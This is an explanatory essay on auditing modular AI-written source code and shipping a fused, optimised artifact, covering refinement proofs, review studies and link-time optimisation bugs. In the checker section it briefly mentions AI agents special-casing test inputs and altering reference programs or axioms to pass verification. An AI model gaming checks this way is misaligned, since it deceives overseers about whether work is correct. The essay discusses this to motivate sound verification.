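# Auditing a modular design and shipping a fused implementation: verified transformation and its hazards

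## Designing in modules and shipping one fused artifact

Many complex products, from trailers to operating systems, consist of modules, which are parts that each do one job and connect only through stated interfaces. Modules make a design easier to review because a reader can check one at a time, but they also tend to make the product slower, heavier or more expensive than if the parts were merged. An old idea in software engineering tries to avoid these drawbacks while keeping review easy, by maintaining two forms of the same design. People read and audit the *modular source*, in which the modules are still separate. Customers receive the *fused artifact*, in which a tool has partly or wholly removed the boundaries between modules. *Fusion* here means any automatic transformation that merges modules to gain performance. In the newest version of the idea, an AI writes the modular source,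 and a proof or an automatic check links the artifact to that source so that the audit still applies after fusion.

### Modular and integral architecture

The vocabulary comes from product design. Ulrich's *The role of product architecture in the manufacturing firm* (1995) defines a product's architecture as the scheme that allocates its functions to physical components. A modular architecture gives each function its own component and decouples the interfaces, so that a useful change to one component does not force a change to its neighbour. An integral architecture breaks one or both of these conditions. In Ulrich's example of a modular cargo trailer, a box keeps the weather off, a bed carries the load, springs suspend the trailer and wheels pass the load to the road. The integral version has slotted upper and lower shells, and the strip of material between two slots acts as a leaf spring,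 so the bodywork is also the suspension.

Ulrich ties this distinction to performance. Some qualities, such as the brightness of a tail light, arise in one region of a product, and a team can perfect that region as a module. Mass, noise and drag arise from most of the components at once, and Ulrich holds that only an integral architecture can optimise them. Several high-performance motorcycles, for instance, have no separate frame, because the cast casing of the motor and transmission is stiff enough to serve as one. A rule of one function per component would forbid this design. Ulrich nevertheless judges that in most cases the simpler management of a modular project far outweighs the lost performance. Fusion is therefore worthwhile only for products where performance matters more. A fused product has to come close to the performance of *integral co-design*, in which engineers design the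 parts together from the start and fix no interfaces in advance.

### What module boundaries cost in software

A program that averages a million patient readings, each a 4-byte signed integer, might have four modules. The first reads them into a buffer, a reserved stretch of memory. The second clips each reading to the range 0–1000 and writes the results into a new buffer. The third computes the mean, and the fourth wipes the readings by overwriting them with zeros. A reviewer can check any one module in a few minutes.

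The copies are the obvious waste. Before the wipe starts, the program writes and reads back two 4 MB buffers, which makes 16 MB of memory traffic to produce a single number. Half of that traffic exists only because clipping and averaging are separate modules. Palkar, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *Weld*, measured the same pattern in the Python data libraries NumPy and Pandas. Each operation in these libraries is well-tuned C code, but programs that chain several of them can run eight times slower than handwritten code because every operation writes its intermediate result to memory. Weld is a system that merges such operations, and it made one workflow over 6 GB of city data 29 times faster on a single thread. About a factor of 3 came from generating better code for each operation. Merging loops within each library gave a further factor of 2.8, and merging them across the two libraries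 gave another 3.5, so removing the boundaries between operations and between libraries accounted for nearly a factor of ten.

Calls take less time, but they add up when modules are small. *Programming language optimizations for modular router configurations* (Kohler, Morris and Chen, 2002) is about Click, a software router that users assemble from small packet-processing modules. In a standard router, a packet passes through sixteen modules. Each handover takes about seven processor cycles, and together these calls account for 9% of the forwarding time. That figure is conservative, because a call takes dozens of cycles when the processor mispredicts its target, and Click's structure makes mispredictions more likely. The patient program makes only four calls, which take negligible time, but it would make a million if the clipping module's function had to be called once for each reading.

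A module that many designs can reuse has to be general, and generality slows it down. *Active Libraries*, a paper on the division of labour between compilers and libraries, traces the slowdown to callbacks and run-time checks of configuration variables, the usual ways to make a component customisable. Click's general packet filter, for example, goes through a table of rules held in memory. With a 17-rule firewall loaded, it took 388 nanoseconds to process a packet that matched the next-to-last rule, while code specialised to those 17 rules took 188 nanoseconds.

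The overhead of duplicated checks is harder to measure, since designers under pressure tend to leave the checks out. If the clipping module and the averaging module each confirm that their buffer has the right length, the program does the same work twice. Click's designers avoided that overhead by giving modules only rudimentary input checks, and many modules assume that an arriving packet uses the expected protocol. This saves work, but modules are meant to let a reviewer judge each one alone, and a module that makes such assumptions can only be judged together with whatever feeds it.

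Programs also ship with library code they never call. A survey of Ubuntu Desktop by Quach and colleagues, cited in *MergeShuffle* (Zhang and Ali-Eldin, 2026), found that programs used on average about 5% of the standard C library. The heaviest user, a media player, used 18%. Unused code still takes up disk and memory, slows start-up, and can contain vulnerabilities. The Heartbleed flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL was in an optional feature that most users did not need. By rebuilding libraries without the unused parts, Zhang and Ali-Eldin cut file size by up to 60%, memory use by up to 16%, and run time, including loading, by up to 32%. The user has to specify beforehand which parts to keep.

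### Parnas's tool and its descendants

Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, advises that each module should hide one design decision from the rest. The paper compares two designs for a program that prints every rotation of every line of a text in alphabetical order. In the conventional design, each processing step is a module, and all the modules depend on how the text is stored in memory, so changing how characters are packed means changing every module. In Parnas's preferred design, only one module depends on the storage format, and the others get characters by calling a function it provides. Only that module has to change if the format does, but every access to a character becomes a procedure call.

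Parnas addressed this problem in a short section, proposing that programmers write as if the functions were ordinary subroutines, while a tool inserts their code directly where that is faster. Once the tool has run, "the separation between modules may not be clear in the final code". He accepted that because the runnable form of a program "need only be used for running"; people use other forms to understand and change it. He also noted that two quite different modularisations could be identical after assembly. Software differs in this respect from Ulrich's trailer, whose modules are still separate parts bolted together in the finished product. If the boundaries between software modules can disappear before the product ships, modular source code does not by itself limit the product to the performance of a modular design.

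He also asked that the machine keep the several representations, together with a program that maps between them, though most accounts of the paper omit this. He wanted them for maintenance, because programmers would have to modify code whose modules they could no longer see. He did not ask for evidence that the assembled program behaves like the modular one.

Click implemented much of the proposal thirty years later. Kohler and colleagues observe that users could always write large specialised modules by hand but would lose flexibility, and that having a program write the modules avoids this loss. Their tools read a router configuration, generate specialised code and write out an equivalent configuration, while the user keeps the simple original. Three such tools together cut the processor time per packet by 34%.

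### What it takes for two programs to agree

To say that a fused artifact "does the same" as its source, one needs some terms from the theory of programming languages.

The *semantics* of a language is the set of rules that define each program's meaning: what it may do on each input. *Observable behaviour* is the program's effects that count under the semantics, typically its outputs and whether it terminates. It usually excludes running time and values left in memory that the program never reads again, so a transformation that preserves observable behaviour could still remove the code that wipes the readings.

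*Refinement* is the relation that a correct optimiser has to preserve. Write $B(P,x)$ for the set of observable behaviours that the semantics allows program $P$ on input $x$. A fused artifact $F$ refines a source $S$ when

$$B(F,x) \subseteq B(S,x) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

The artifact does only what the source permits, but it can fix choices that the source left open. For example, if the averaging module may round the mean either up or down, a compiled program that always rounds down refines it, although the two are not equal. A source that specifies more than necessary leaves the optimiser fewer such choices. Parnas acknowledged that his own design did this by specifying an unnecessary order for the rotated lines.

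*Undefined behaviour* is a situation in which the language places no requirements on the compiled program. In C, adding two signed integers is undefined if the result does not fit. The patient program avoids this only because it clips readings to at most 1000. A million of them sum to at most 1,000,000,000, and a 4-byte signed integer holds values up to 2,147,483,647. If the averaging module received raw readings instead, the sum could overflow. If it did, $B(S,x)$ would contain every possible behaviour, so any artifact would refine the source on that input.

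*Inlining* replaces a function call with the function's body, as Parnas wanted his tool to do. This removes the overhead of the call and lets the optimiser work on caller and callee together. An *intermediate representation* is the internal language in which a compiler performs its optimisations. Weld depends on one. Each library describes its operations as loops in a small common language, so the optimiser can merge loops from libraries that were written independently.

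A *proof assistant* is software, such as Lean or Rocq, that checks each step of a proof written by a person or an AI system. The *trusted base* is everything the proof does not cover that must still be right for its guarantee to hold.

### The four steps with an AI

In the AI version, an AI writes the modular source, people audit it, an optimiser fuses it, and a checker compares the fused artifact with the source. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) describes the core of this process. A person and an AI draft a slow program that is obviously correct, and it serves as the specification. The AI then writes a fast version and proves that the two are equivalent. De Moura is a developer of Lean and so has a stake in this approach, but he also reports a trial. An AI agent rewrote the compression library zlib as readable Lean code, ran the library's existing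 tests on it, and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original for inputs under a gigabyte. The step that matters most for fusion, an optimised version with a proof of equivalence, was still in progress when he wrote in February 2026.

An audit of the source could carry over to the product because set inclusion is transitive. Let $A(x)$ be the behaviours that the auditors would accept on input $x$. The audit should establish that $B(S,x) \subseteq A(x)$, and the checker should establish that $B(F,x) \subseteq B(S,x)$. If both hold, then $B(F,x) \subseteq A(x)$, so the product does nothing that the auditors would have rejected, and nobody needs to read the fused code.

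The argument requires the AI to write a complete source program in a language with precise semantics. Everything the auditors care about has to appear in that program as observable behaviour, because the optimiser may discard the rest. The source does not have to be fast, since a reference program can be the simplest correct algorithm, as *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) points out. The AI is therefore under less pressure to write clever code, which makes the source easier for people to read.

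The auditors have to reach a judgement about every input. They also have to rule out undefined behaviour, because the checker will accept any behaviour from the compiled program on an input where the source is undefined. A reviewer can easily overlook this by reading the sum in the averaging module as ordinary arithmetic, without asking whether it can overflow. That reviewer has then approved a program that the compiler is not obliged to produce. The auditors' inclusion still rests on human judgement, even when the checker's inclusion is a theorem.

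The optimiser must produce a faster program and, if the checker works from proofs, supply a proof, but it need not be trustworthy. It can be an ordinary compiler, an AI that rewrites the program outright, or a compiler that AI agents have extended. In *CompCert4Lean* (2026), for example, agents moved a verified C compiler from Rocq to Lean and then added new optimisations with new correctness proofs.

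Correctness depends on the checker rather than the optimiser. Tests are not enough, because they cover only the inputs they contain, and AI agents have learned to special-case those inputs. The checker must compare the optimised code with the exact source that the auditors read, and the comparison must cover all inputs. Ye and colleagues run their check in a fresh copy of the code, where the optimising agent cannot alter the reference program or add an axiom. When a rewrite spans a whole module, the proof has to show only that the functions the module exports still agree with the originals, and everything inside may change. By the same reasoning, a fused program has to be compared only at its outermost interface. The relation that the checker enforces matters as much as its rigour. Ye and colleagues require equality, and warn that a looser relation can let a rewrite drop behaviour that callers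 rely on.

A verified transformation still depends on a trusted base. De Moura wants the part of the proof assistant that checks proofs to be a few thousand lines long, with independent reimplementations as a cross-check, so that nobody has to trust the AI or the large tools around it. That checker is much smaller than an optimising compiler, but it is only part of that base. Ye and colleagues prove their results inside Lean's logic and rely on Lean's compiler and runtime system to turn the proved program into machine code that behaves as proved. Their proofs do not cover input and output, because Lean does not define what reading a file does. In the patient program, the proofs would not cover the module that fetches the readings unless someone first modelled the device or file it reads from.

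## What the human auditors read, and what it must contain

An audit covers only the text that the auditors read. In the AI version of the process, this text is a program, but people could approve a list of properties or an abstract specification instead. The value of a later proof about the fused artifact depends on which of these they approve.

### Properties, specifications and reference programs

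A list of properties states facts that must hold on every run. For the patient program, the list might require that the program terminates, never reads outside its buffers, and reports a mean between 0 and 1000. A reviewer can judge each property without reading code, but gaps in the list are much harder to notice. A program that reports 500 for every patient satisfies all three properties, so if the checker proves only those, an optimiser could substitute that program for the intended one.

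An abstract behavioural specification defines the right result without fixing how to compute it. For readings $r_1,\dots,r_n$, the patient program should report

$$m=\left\lfloor\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(1000,\max(0,r_i))\right\rfloor,$$

where the outer brackets round down. This excludes the constant 500, and a reviewer can compare a single formula with what the clinic wants. But the formula has no value when $n=0$, and it does not cover a device that disconnects halfway through. A proof that the artifact meets this specification guarantees the reported number wherever the formula applies, and nothing elsewhere.

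A valid proof can also rest on a wrong specification. *AuXSpec* (2026), a project on automatically turning requirements into formal specifications, has a test set of 300 problems. Each includes a postcondition, which is a formal statement of what counts as a correct output, and a program that decides whether a given output meets it. People found nine of the 14 known specification errors in this set by review alone, after a proof had established that the program and the postcondition agreed. In those nine cases, both expressed the wrong requirement. *Intent Formalization* (2026) explains that only the user can judge whether a specification is correct, because the intent exists only in the user's mind. Reviewers can at least try a specification on worked examples before anyone writes the code.

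AI-written specifications need this scrutiny too. In one experiment in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), language models received a requirement and a faulty program and had to write a formal specification. A faithful specification would make the program fail verification. Only about a quarter of each model's specifications were correct. An AI is in a similar position when it specifies a program it has just written, because it can also see the code.

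Ye and colleagues use the reference program as the specification, which a reviewer can run as well as read. They argue that separate specifications are hard to write, that even carefully curated ones contain errors, and that an AI optimiser can satisfy an incomplete one while dropping whatever the specification omits. A reference program leaves no such gap in the results it returns, because it does something definite on every input and a proof of equality covers all inputs.

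The reference program has a definite behaviour even on inputs nobody considered. In Lean, dividing an integer by zero gives zero, so a straightforward Lean version of the patient program would report a mean of 0 for a patient with no readings. An optimised version would have to do the same to be proved equivalent, so faults in the reference survive optimisation. Ye and colleagues' own programs are Lean translations of existing software. Across 40 translated programs, the translations passed 87.68% of the tests that the originals passed. The optimised versions are provably equal to the translations, so they keep any deviation from the originals.

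Requiring the artifact to equal the reference also preserves accidental behavior, such as an order of results that nobody asked for. The reference program shows what happens, but it may not show what the author intended. If the clipping module cuts readings off at 100, an auditor can't tell from its code alone that the limit should have been 1000. A short list of required properties can help. If someone proves that the reference's results have a property, the artifact's results have it too, because the two are equal. Ye and colleagues describe this older practice, in which engineers prove a simple implementation correct and then refine it into a fast one. Because this took so much work by hand, engineers reserved it for critical areas such as cryptography.

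### Whether modular source is easier to review

The strategy assumes that people find more faults in modular source than in fused code. *Aspect-Oriented Programming* (Kiczales, Lamping and colleagues, 1997) gives the best-known illustration, an image-processing component of a character-recognition system. In the clean version, each filter is a procedure that takes whole images and returns a new one. The filter for horizontal edges, for example, combines a filter for top edges with one for bottom edges. This version has 768 lines, but it wastes time and memory on intermediate images. A hand-optimised version has 35,213 lines, about 46 times as many.

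Loop fusion accounts for only part of that growth. The long version also stores intermediate results for reuse, plans its memory allocation in advance and uses specialised data structures. Kiczales and colleagues call it extremely difficult to maintain, because even a small change requires a programmer to untangle the code mentally and then tangle it again. This is the developers' own judgement. They ran no experiment with programmers, which they said was beyond the scope of their work.

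Their third version is an early form of auditing one text and shipping another. Its 1,039 lines contain the filters and three separate programs that specify how to fuse loops, share results and limit memory. A tool of 3,520 lines combines them into C code. That code ran more than 100 times faster than the clean version but about four times slower than the hand-optimised one, which they attribute to their code generator not packing its data. A reviewer would have far less to read but, without a checker, would also have to trust the fusion rules and the tool.

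Data on defects are more useful than line counts, which are a poor guide to errors. Sturtevant (2013), in *System design and the cost of architectural complexity*, studied eight releases of a commercial C++ product, each with 9,937 to 13,941 source files. For every file, he counted the files it depended on, directly or through a chain of other files, and the files that depended on it. *Core* files had high counts for both, and *peripheral* files had low counts for both. He then related these categories to the number of changes developers made to fix bugs, controlling for a file's size, its age, its other changes and the complexity of the code inside it.

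Sturtevant's study of a single firm found that core files needed 3.4 times as many bug fixes as otherwise similar peripheral files. A core file whose own code was also complex needed about eight times as many as a simple peripheral one. All of these files were separate units of text, so splitting a program into files is not enough. The files also need few dependencies. The evidence is observational, and difficult functions may need both more dependencies and more repairs, whatever the architecture. The study also excluded code that appeared to be machine-generated, as a fused artifact would be.

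*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Singh and colleagues that comes closer to what reviewers do. In it, 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision, while the experimenters varied the complexity of the code and whether a label attributed it to a person or an AI. Developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, but the label had no statistically supported effect. This supports giving auditors simple code, although complexity in a short revision differs from fusion across a whole program. None of these three studies ran a direct test, which would give one group of reviewers the modular version of a program and another group the fused version, then count the faults each group found.

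### How people review AI-written code

Simple source helps only if somebody reads it carefully. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program, in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. No one, human or AI, had reviewed 61% of them. That figure partly reflects the repositories. In those with pull requests from both people and AI agents, 29% of the AI-written ones went unreviewed, compared with 35% of the human-written ones.

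The larger difference was in who reviewed the requests. Among reviewed requests in those repositories, humans alone reviewed 8% of the AI-written ones and 25% of the human-written ones. AI agents alone reviewed more than half of each group. Even human review may involve little scrutiny, since Duma and colleagues' category for it includes remarks such as "thanks". Ordinary GitHub review is therefore a poor substitute for the audit that fusion relies on, in which people must judge the whole source before any tool merges it.

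Reviewers report being stricter with AI-written code. In the survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman and colleagues, 61% required more evidence before approving it, and 44% would block approval if doubts remained, against 19% for human-written code. But they may not read it more thoroughly. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners reading four Python files. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to an AI. Participants looked at those passages for up to 60% longer, but their eyes made jumps of similar length, which the researchers interpret as no change in thoroughness. The study did not measure how many faults participants caught.

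Weak review of AI-written code might lead to extra repairs later. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) looked for this in one company. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week of an AI-labelled change, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. In a direct comparison, the two effects differed by 0.3 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The developers were busier in general, with no clear sign of extra repair work. The study calls this result suggestive because its data could not show whether a fix concerned the same files as the earlier change.

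### Faults between modules

Reviewers who correctly approve every module can still approve a faulty program. Suppose the module that reads the patient's device records −1 whenever a sensor comes loose, as documented in its interface. The clipping module changes every negative value to 0. The averaging module then counts each of those zeros as a real reading, so the mean is too low. Each module meets its own description, so a reviewer can find the fault only by following a value through all three.

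The wipe could fail in a similar way. Its module overwrites whichever buffer it receives, which a reviewer can easily confirm. But the clipping module writes a second copy of the data to a new buffer, and the clipped readings stay in memory unless the code that connects the modules passes both buffers to the wipe.

Other faults come from one module's assumptions about another. The averaging module relies on there being at most 2,147,483 readings, each at most 1000. Someone who reuses it for three million readings could get a sum of three billion, which overflows. The design should therefore include, for each module, what it requires of its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. The auditors can then check at every connection that the guarantee implies the requirement. Here, the clipping module guarantees the range of the readings, but some other module has to guarantee their number.

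Conventions that a team takes for granted are harder to check because the code may contain no trace of them. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small experiments in which AI models reviewed Python functions, each with one planted bug. One function interpolated interest rates with a method that broke an unstated convention. In all five runs of one experiment, the AI reviewer raised an unrelated concern about sorting and declared the implementation correct. The test was tiny and had no human reviewers, but a person who did not know the convention would have had no more information than the AI had.

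Some concerns do not fit into any one module. Kiczales and colleagues give failure handling and the coordination of simultaneous tasks as examples. Adding good failure handling to a simple prototype usually takes many small changes throughout the system, because the right response depends on what the rest of the program was doing. A reviewer of one module sees only part of how the system handles failures. Auditors therefore need to read the connecting code and trace complete scenarios, such as a device disconnecting. The equivalence proof will not reveal faults in the connections, because it compares the fused artifact with the modules as connected, including any such faults.

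### Requirements that the code does not express

The wipe has a further problem, even when the source calls it correctly on every buffer. Take a patient with three readings, 200, 1400 and 600. After clipping they are 200, 1000 and 600, so the program reports 600 and stops. Let $S$ be the source and $S'$ the same source without the wipe. If observable behaviour consists of outputs and termination, then

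$$B(S,x)=B(S',x)=\{(\text{output }600,\ \text{terminates})\}.$$

At the end of the run, $S$ leaves zeros in memory and $S'$ leaves the patient's readings, but neither set includes this difference. The same argument applies to every input, because nothing reads the buffers after the wipe. $S'$ is therefore a correct refinement of $S$, and an optimiser may replace $S$ with it. Requiring equality instead of refinement would not rule out $S'$, since the two sets are identical.

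One remedy is to treat the contents of memory at exit as observable behaviour. The two programs then differ, so the checker must reject the removal. The auditors also need the purpose stated, such as "no reading remains in memory", because an instruction to clear particular buffers would not cover new copies that fusion creates.

An ordinary semantics leaves out several other requirements. Under it, a late result is the same as a timely one, a duplicate calculation always agrees with the original, and a barrier between two modules makes no difference as long as both work correctly. The table lists what the modular source must state for fusion to respect these requirements, with illustrative figures for the patient program.

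| Requirement | What the source must state | Example for the patient program |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets | Which data are confidential, and where they must leave no trace | No reading remains in memory at exit, and running time does not depend on the readings' values |
| Timing | Deadlines and any minimum delays | The mean appears within 50 milliseconds of the last reading |
| Memory | Peak use, and whether the program may request more after start-up | At most 12 MB, all reserved at start-up |
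| Redundancy | Which calculations must happen more than once, and what keeps them independent | Two separately written modules compute the mean, and the program raises an alarm if they disagree |
| Isolation | Which modules must be unable to reach each other's memory or privileges | A fault in the device-reading module cannot alter the other modules' data |
| Permitted numerical error | How far a result may deviate, and from what | The reported mean is within 1 of the exact mean |

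These statements can be kept out of the modules. For a digital library, Kiczales and colleagues wrote the rules for network traffic in a small separate language. One line specifies that when a repository returns a book from a search, only the book's ISBN should cross the network at first. A reviewer can read that line without studying the code that sends the data. But the rule constrains the artifact only if a tool enforces it or a checker tests for it.

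The form of the statement depends on the checker. A proof of equal results establishes nothing about speed, but Ye and colleagues point to a Lean library in which a computation can return a step count along with its value. A proof can then bound the number of steps under a stated cost model, though this does not guarantee that the code meets a deadline in milliseconds on a real processor. For simultaneous tasks, they propose comparing the sequences of events that callers can observe.

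Allowing for numerical error requires a weaker relation than equality, such as $|F(x)-S(x)|\le\varepsilon$, where $S(x)$ and $F(x)$ are the results of the source and the fused artifact. An optimiser could then add floating-point numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding. But tolerances add up over successive transformations. If two fusion steps may each shift the mean by 1, together they may shift it by 2. The auditors then have to be satisfied that every result within the total tolerance is acceptable, including results that the reference program would never produce.

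## Link-time optimisation: fusing modules without a proof

Mainstream C and C++ compilers can fuse modules, but they provide no proof that the result refines the source. In an ordinary build, the compiler translates each source file separately, and a program called a *linker* joins the results into one executable. *Interprocedural optimisation*, which uses or changes more than one function at a time, is therefore limited to functions in the same file. If each module of the patient program has its own file, the compiler cannot inline the clipping function into the code that calls it. *Link-time optimisation* removes this limit by running part of the optimiser after the linker has gathered all the files.

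### From separate files to one program

The compiler first translates each file into its intermediate representation and saves the result for the linker. The design document for the link-time optimiser in LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler system, illustrates the next steps with a small example. One file has a private variable `i`, which starts at 0. In the same file, `foo2` sets `i` to −1, and `foo1` calls `foo3` if `i` is negative. `foo3` calls `foo4`, which is in another file and prints a message.

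The linker reads both files and lists the functions that each one defines and uses. Nothing calls `foo2`, so the optimiser deletes it. Now nothing can change `i`, so the test for a negative value always fails and the optimiser can delete `foo3` too. The linker then updates its list, finds that `foo4` has no callers left, and removes it from the other file. A compiler given only the first file would have to keep `foo2`, because some other file might call it.

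These deletions are correct only if the linker's list is complete. If a plug-in will look up `foo2` by name while the program runs, someone has to tell the linker to keep it.

With all the files available, the optimiser can also inline functions across modules and propagate constants. Suppose the clipping module takes its two limits as parameters so other programs can reuse it. If the patient program always passes 0 and 1000, the optimiser can write those numbers directly into the code.

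Indirect calls are harder because the program looks up the target's address only as it runs. *ThinLTO* (Johnson, Amini and Li, 2017) describes how LLVM handles frequent indirect calls using a *profile*, a record of what the program did in earlier runs. LLVM adds a test for the one or two usual targets and a direct call to each, which makes them candidates for inlining. Any other address still goes through the original indirect call, so an unrepresentative profile can slow the program but does not change its results.

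### Full link-time optimisation and ThinLTO

Full link-time optimisation merges the intermediate representation of all files into one large module. *A Deep Dive into Function Inlining and its Security Implications* (2025) notes that this exposes every function to inlining but takes a lot of memory and compile time. It also slows down rebuilds, since changing one file means optimising the merged module again.

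ThinLTO, which Johnson and colleagues introduced, merges only summaries. The compiler writes a short summary of each file next to its intermediate representation, listing the size of each function and what it calls or refers to. The linker combines the summaries into a graph of the whole program and decides which functions each file should import from others. Only this step has to run serially. Separate processes then optimise the files in parallel, each with its own copies of the imported functions.

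By default, a file imports any function it calls that has fewer than 100 instructions. The limit falls by 30% at each further step along a chain of calls, because the optimiser is less likely to inline distant functions. For calls that a profile marks as frequent, the limit is 300 and does not fall. In one test program, an old version of GCC, the average file imported about 50 functions from 18 other files, and the optimiser inlined nearly half of those functions.

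When Johnson and colleagues turned off importing, most of ThinLTO's speed gains on a standard set of benchmarks disappeared. One benchmark, a path-finding program, kept about 90% of its gain through *internalisation*, in which the linker establishes that no other file uses a function or variable, so the compiler can treat it as private. The compiler can then remove a private function's unused parameters, or delete the function after inlining the only call to it.

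The two methods differ widely in the time and memory they need. Johnson and colleagues built a Google advertising server on a machine with 64 GB of memory. LLVM's full link-time optimisation had not finished after two hours, and GCC's could not complete its serial step. ThinLTO finished in under seven and a half minutes and used 3.6 GB. Those compilers date from 2016, but link-time optimisation is still slow. *mold* (2026), a paper on a fast linker, leaves it out of the speed tests because the optimiser accounts for most of the running time with any linker.

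The same paper notes that developers typically use link-time optimisation only for production builds, so the program they run and debug during development is unfused. Unless they also run their tests on the production build, the fused program ships untested.

### Fusing the patient program

In C, the clipping and averaging modules might look like this:

```c
/* clip.c */
void clip(const int *raw, int *out, int n) {
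    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        out[i] = raw[i] < 0 ? 0 : raw[i] > 1000 ? 1000 : raw[i];
}

/* mean.c */
int mean(const int *v, int n) {
    int sum = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        sum += v[i];
    return sum / n;
}
```

Both functions above are small enough for ThinLTO to import, and once the optimiser has inlined them, it could merge their loops:

```c
int sum = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
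    int r = raw[i];
    sum += r < 0 ? 0 : r > 1000 ? 1000 : r;
}
int result = sum / n;
```

Fusing the modules removes the second buffer, along with a 4 MB write and a 4 MB read, so memory traffic falls from 16 MB to 8 MB. The first buffer stays because the operating system fills it, and the linker has no intermediate representation of the operating system to merge.

Before doing this, the optimiser must establish that both loops run the same number of times and that nothing between them has an effect that depends on the first loop having finished. The two buffers must not overlap. If they did, storing a clipped value could change a reading that the loop had not yet reached, and a version without that store would compute a different mean. The running total must not share memory with either buffer. No other code may read the second buffer, so its address must not have reached a function the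 optimiser cannot inspect.

Link-time optimisation helps with all of these because the optimiser now has access to the code that creates the buffers and passes them on, but it does not guarantee that the two loops will be merged. A C compiler has to recover the loops' structure from low-level code, whereas Weld's common language makes it explicit. If the optimiser cannot establish one of the facts, it has to keep both loops, which leaves the program slower but correct. If it wrongly assumes one, the program can report a wrong mean.

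The wipe doesn't block the merge, since it writes to the buffers without reading them. Once the second buffer is gone, it no longer needs wiping, but the optimiser can still delete the wipe of the first.

### Profiles and code layout

After these steps the program has the right instructions, but their order may slow it down. Processors fetch instructions from small, fast memories called caches, so a large program runs faster if its most-used code is close together. Compilers can use profiles to arrange this. According to *From Profiling to Optimization* (2025), a survey, full link-time optimisation applies a profile to the merged program, while ThinLTO's linker passes the same profile to each parallel process.

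*Post-link* tools go further and rearrange a program that the compiler has already optimised. The best known are Facebook's BOLT (Panchenko, Auler and colleagues, 2018) and Google's Propeller. Both work on *basic blocks*, runs of instructions with no jumps into or out of the middle. They put blocks that usually run in sequence next to each other and move rarely used blocks elsewhere. Apart from splitting off the rarely used blocks, they have arranged the blocks of one function at a time.

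*AI-PROPELLER* (Mamatha Ananda, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lets the layout cross function boundaries. An AI system repeatedly edited the part of Propeller that chooses the order of blocks, and an automatic tuner compiled and timed the candidates on real hardware. In the compiler Clang, for example, a name-lookup function calls a small helper twice. The ordinary build placed the two functions about 24 MB apart in memory, and Propeller brought their frequently used parts within 25 KB of each other. The new version split up the lookup function and placed the relevant pieces 0.2 KB from the helper. It split about 5,000 of Clang's roughly 15,000 frequently used functions into more than two pieces, including one into 57.

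That search selected for speed and produced no proof. The risk is smaller than with an AI that rewrites the program itself, because the edited code only determines the order in which the program's code is laid out. As long as the rest of Propeller adjusts the jumps correctly, a poor order slows the program without changing its results.

### Measured gains

The table gives gains on large programs, each relative to a build that already had the optimisations in the second column.

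| Program | Baseline | Added step | Gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clang | Ordinary optimised build | ThinLTO | 5–8% | Johnson and colleagues |
| Facebook data-centre applications | Link-time optimisation and profile-guided ordering of functions | BOLT | Up to 8.0% | Panchenko and colleagues |
| Clang | Link-time optimisation, profiles and the best existing block layout | Layout across functions | 1.6% | Mamatha Ananda and colleagues |
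| Google Search | Production build with the same kind of block layout | Layout across functions | 0.23% | Mamatha Ananda and colleagues |

Full link-time optimisation made Clang faster by about as much as ThinLTO did. Mamatha Ananda and colleagues also cite a gain of 7.3% on Clang from Propeller's original layout. These figures come from different machines and versions, so they cannot simply be added, but each later step did produce a further gain.

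The two gains from 2026 are small because little room for improvement remained. Mamatha Ananda and colleagues isolated the effect of function boundaries by keeping the new order within each function of Clang but forcing each function back into one piece. The gain fell from 1.6% to about 0.3%. Layout rules learned on Clang made no difference to Google Search, which needed its own training run to gain 0.23%.

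These results fall far short of the factor of nearly ten that Weld gained by removing boundaries between data operations. Clang's programmers had presumably already avoided passing gigabytes of intermediate results between small modules. A program that an AI wrote in small modules to help reviewers might have more such waste to remove, but the benchmarks in the table do not test this.

### Tests, fuzzing and wide use

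Developers of unverified compilers rely on testing instead of a proof. Each major compiler has a large suite of test programs, and developers add a case when they fix a bug. Researchers supplement these suites with *fuzzing*, which generates huge numbers of random programs and looks for any that the compiler mishandles. Users then find some of the remaining bugs through millions of ordinary builds. The most dangerous bugs are *miscompilations*, in which the compiler reports no error but produces a program that behaves wrongly.

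*Randomized Stress-Testing of Link-Time Optimizers* (Le, Sun and Su, 2015) applies this kind of testing to fusion. Its tool, Proteus, compiles a random C program without link-time optimisation and records its output. It then splits the program so that each function has its own file, compiles the files at randomly chosen optimisation levels, and links them with link-time optimisation. Any difference in output points to a bug, since splitting a program into files should not change what it does.

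In 11 months they reported 37 bugs, 12 in GCC and 25 in LLVM, of which 28 were miscompilations. Only the split programs exposed eight of the GCC bugs and five of the LLVM bugs. By the end of January 2015, GCC's developers had fixed 11 of their 12 bugs, while LLVM's had confirmed nine and fixed none. Many of the bugs were also present in earlier stable releases.

Three of the GCC miscompilations show how merging can go wrong:

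- In bug 64684, one function set a variable to −1, called a function in another file that set it to 0, and then kept only the lowest bit. The answer should have been 0. GCC's analysis had wrongly recorded that the called function did not modify the variable, so the program computed 1. Merging the loops in the patient program depends on facts of just this kind.
- In bug 60404, a function saved a number and then increased it by one. GCC had already optimised the file, but the link step treated it as unoptimised and stored the old and new values in the same place. The program saved 1 instead of 0. GCC compiled the same files correctly without link-time optimisation.
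- In bug 60319, a loop counted upwards until its variable wrapped round to a negative number. GCC compiled the file at a level that permits such wrapping, but linked it at a level that treats signed overflow as undefined. It replaced the exit test with one that always succeeds, and the loop never ended.

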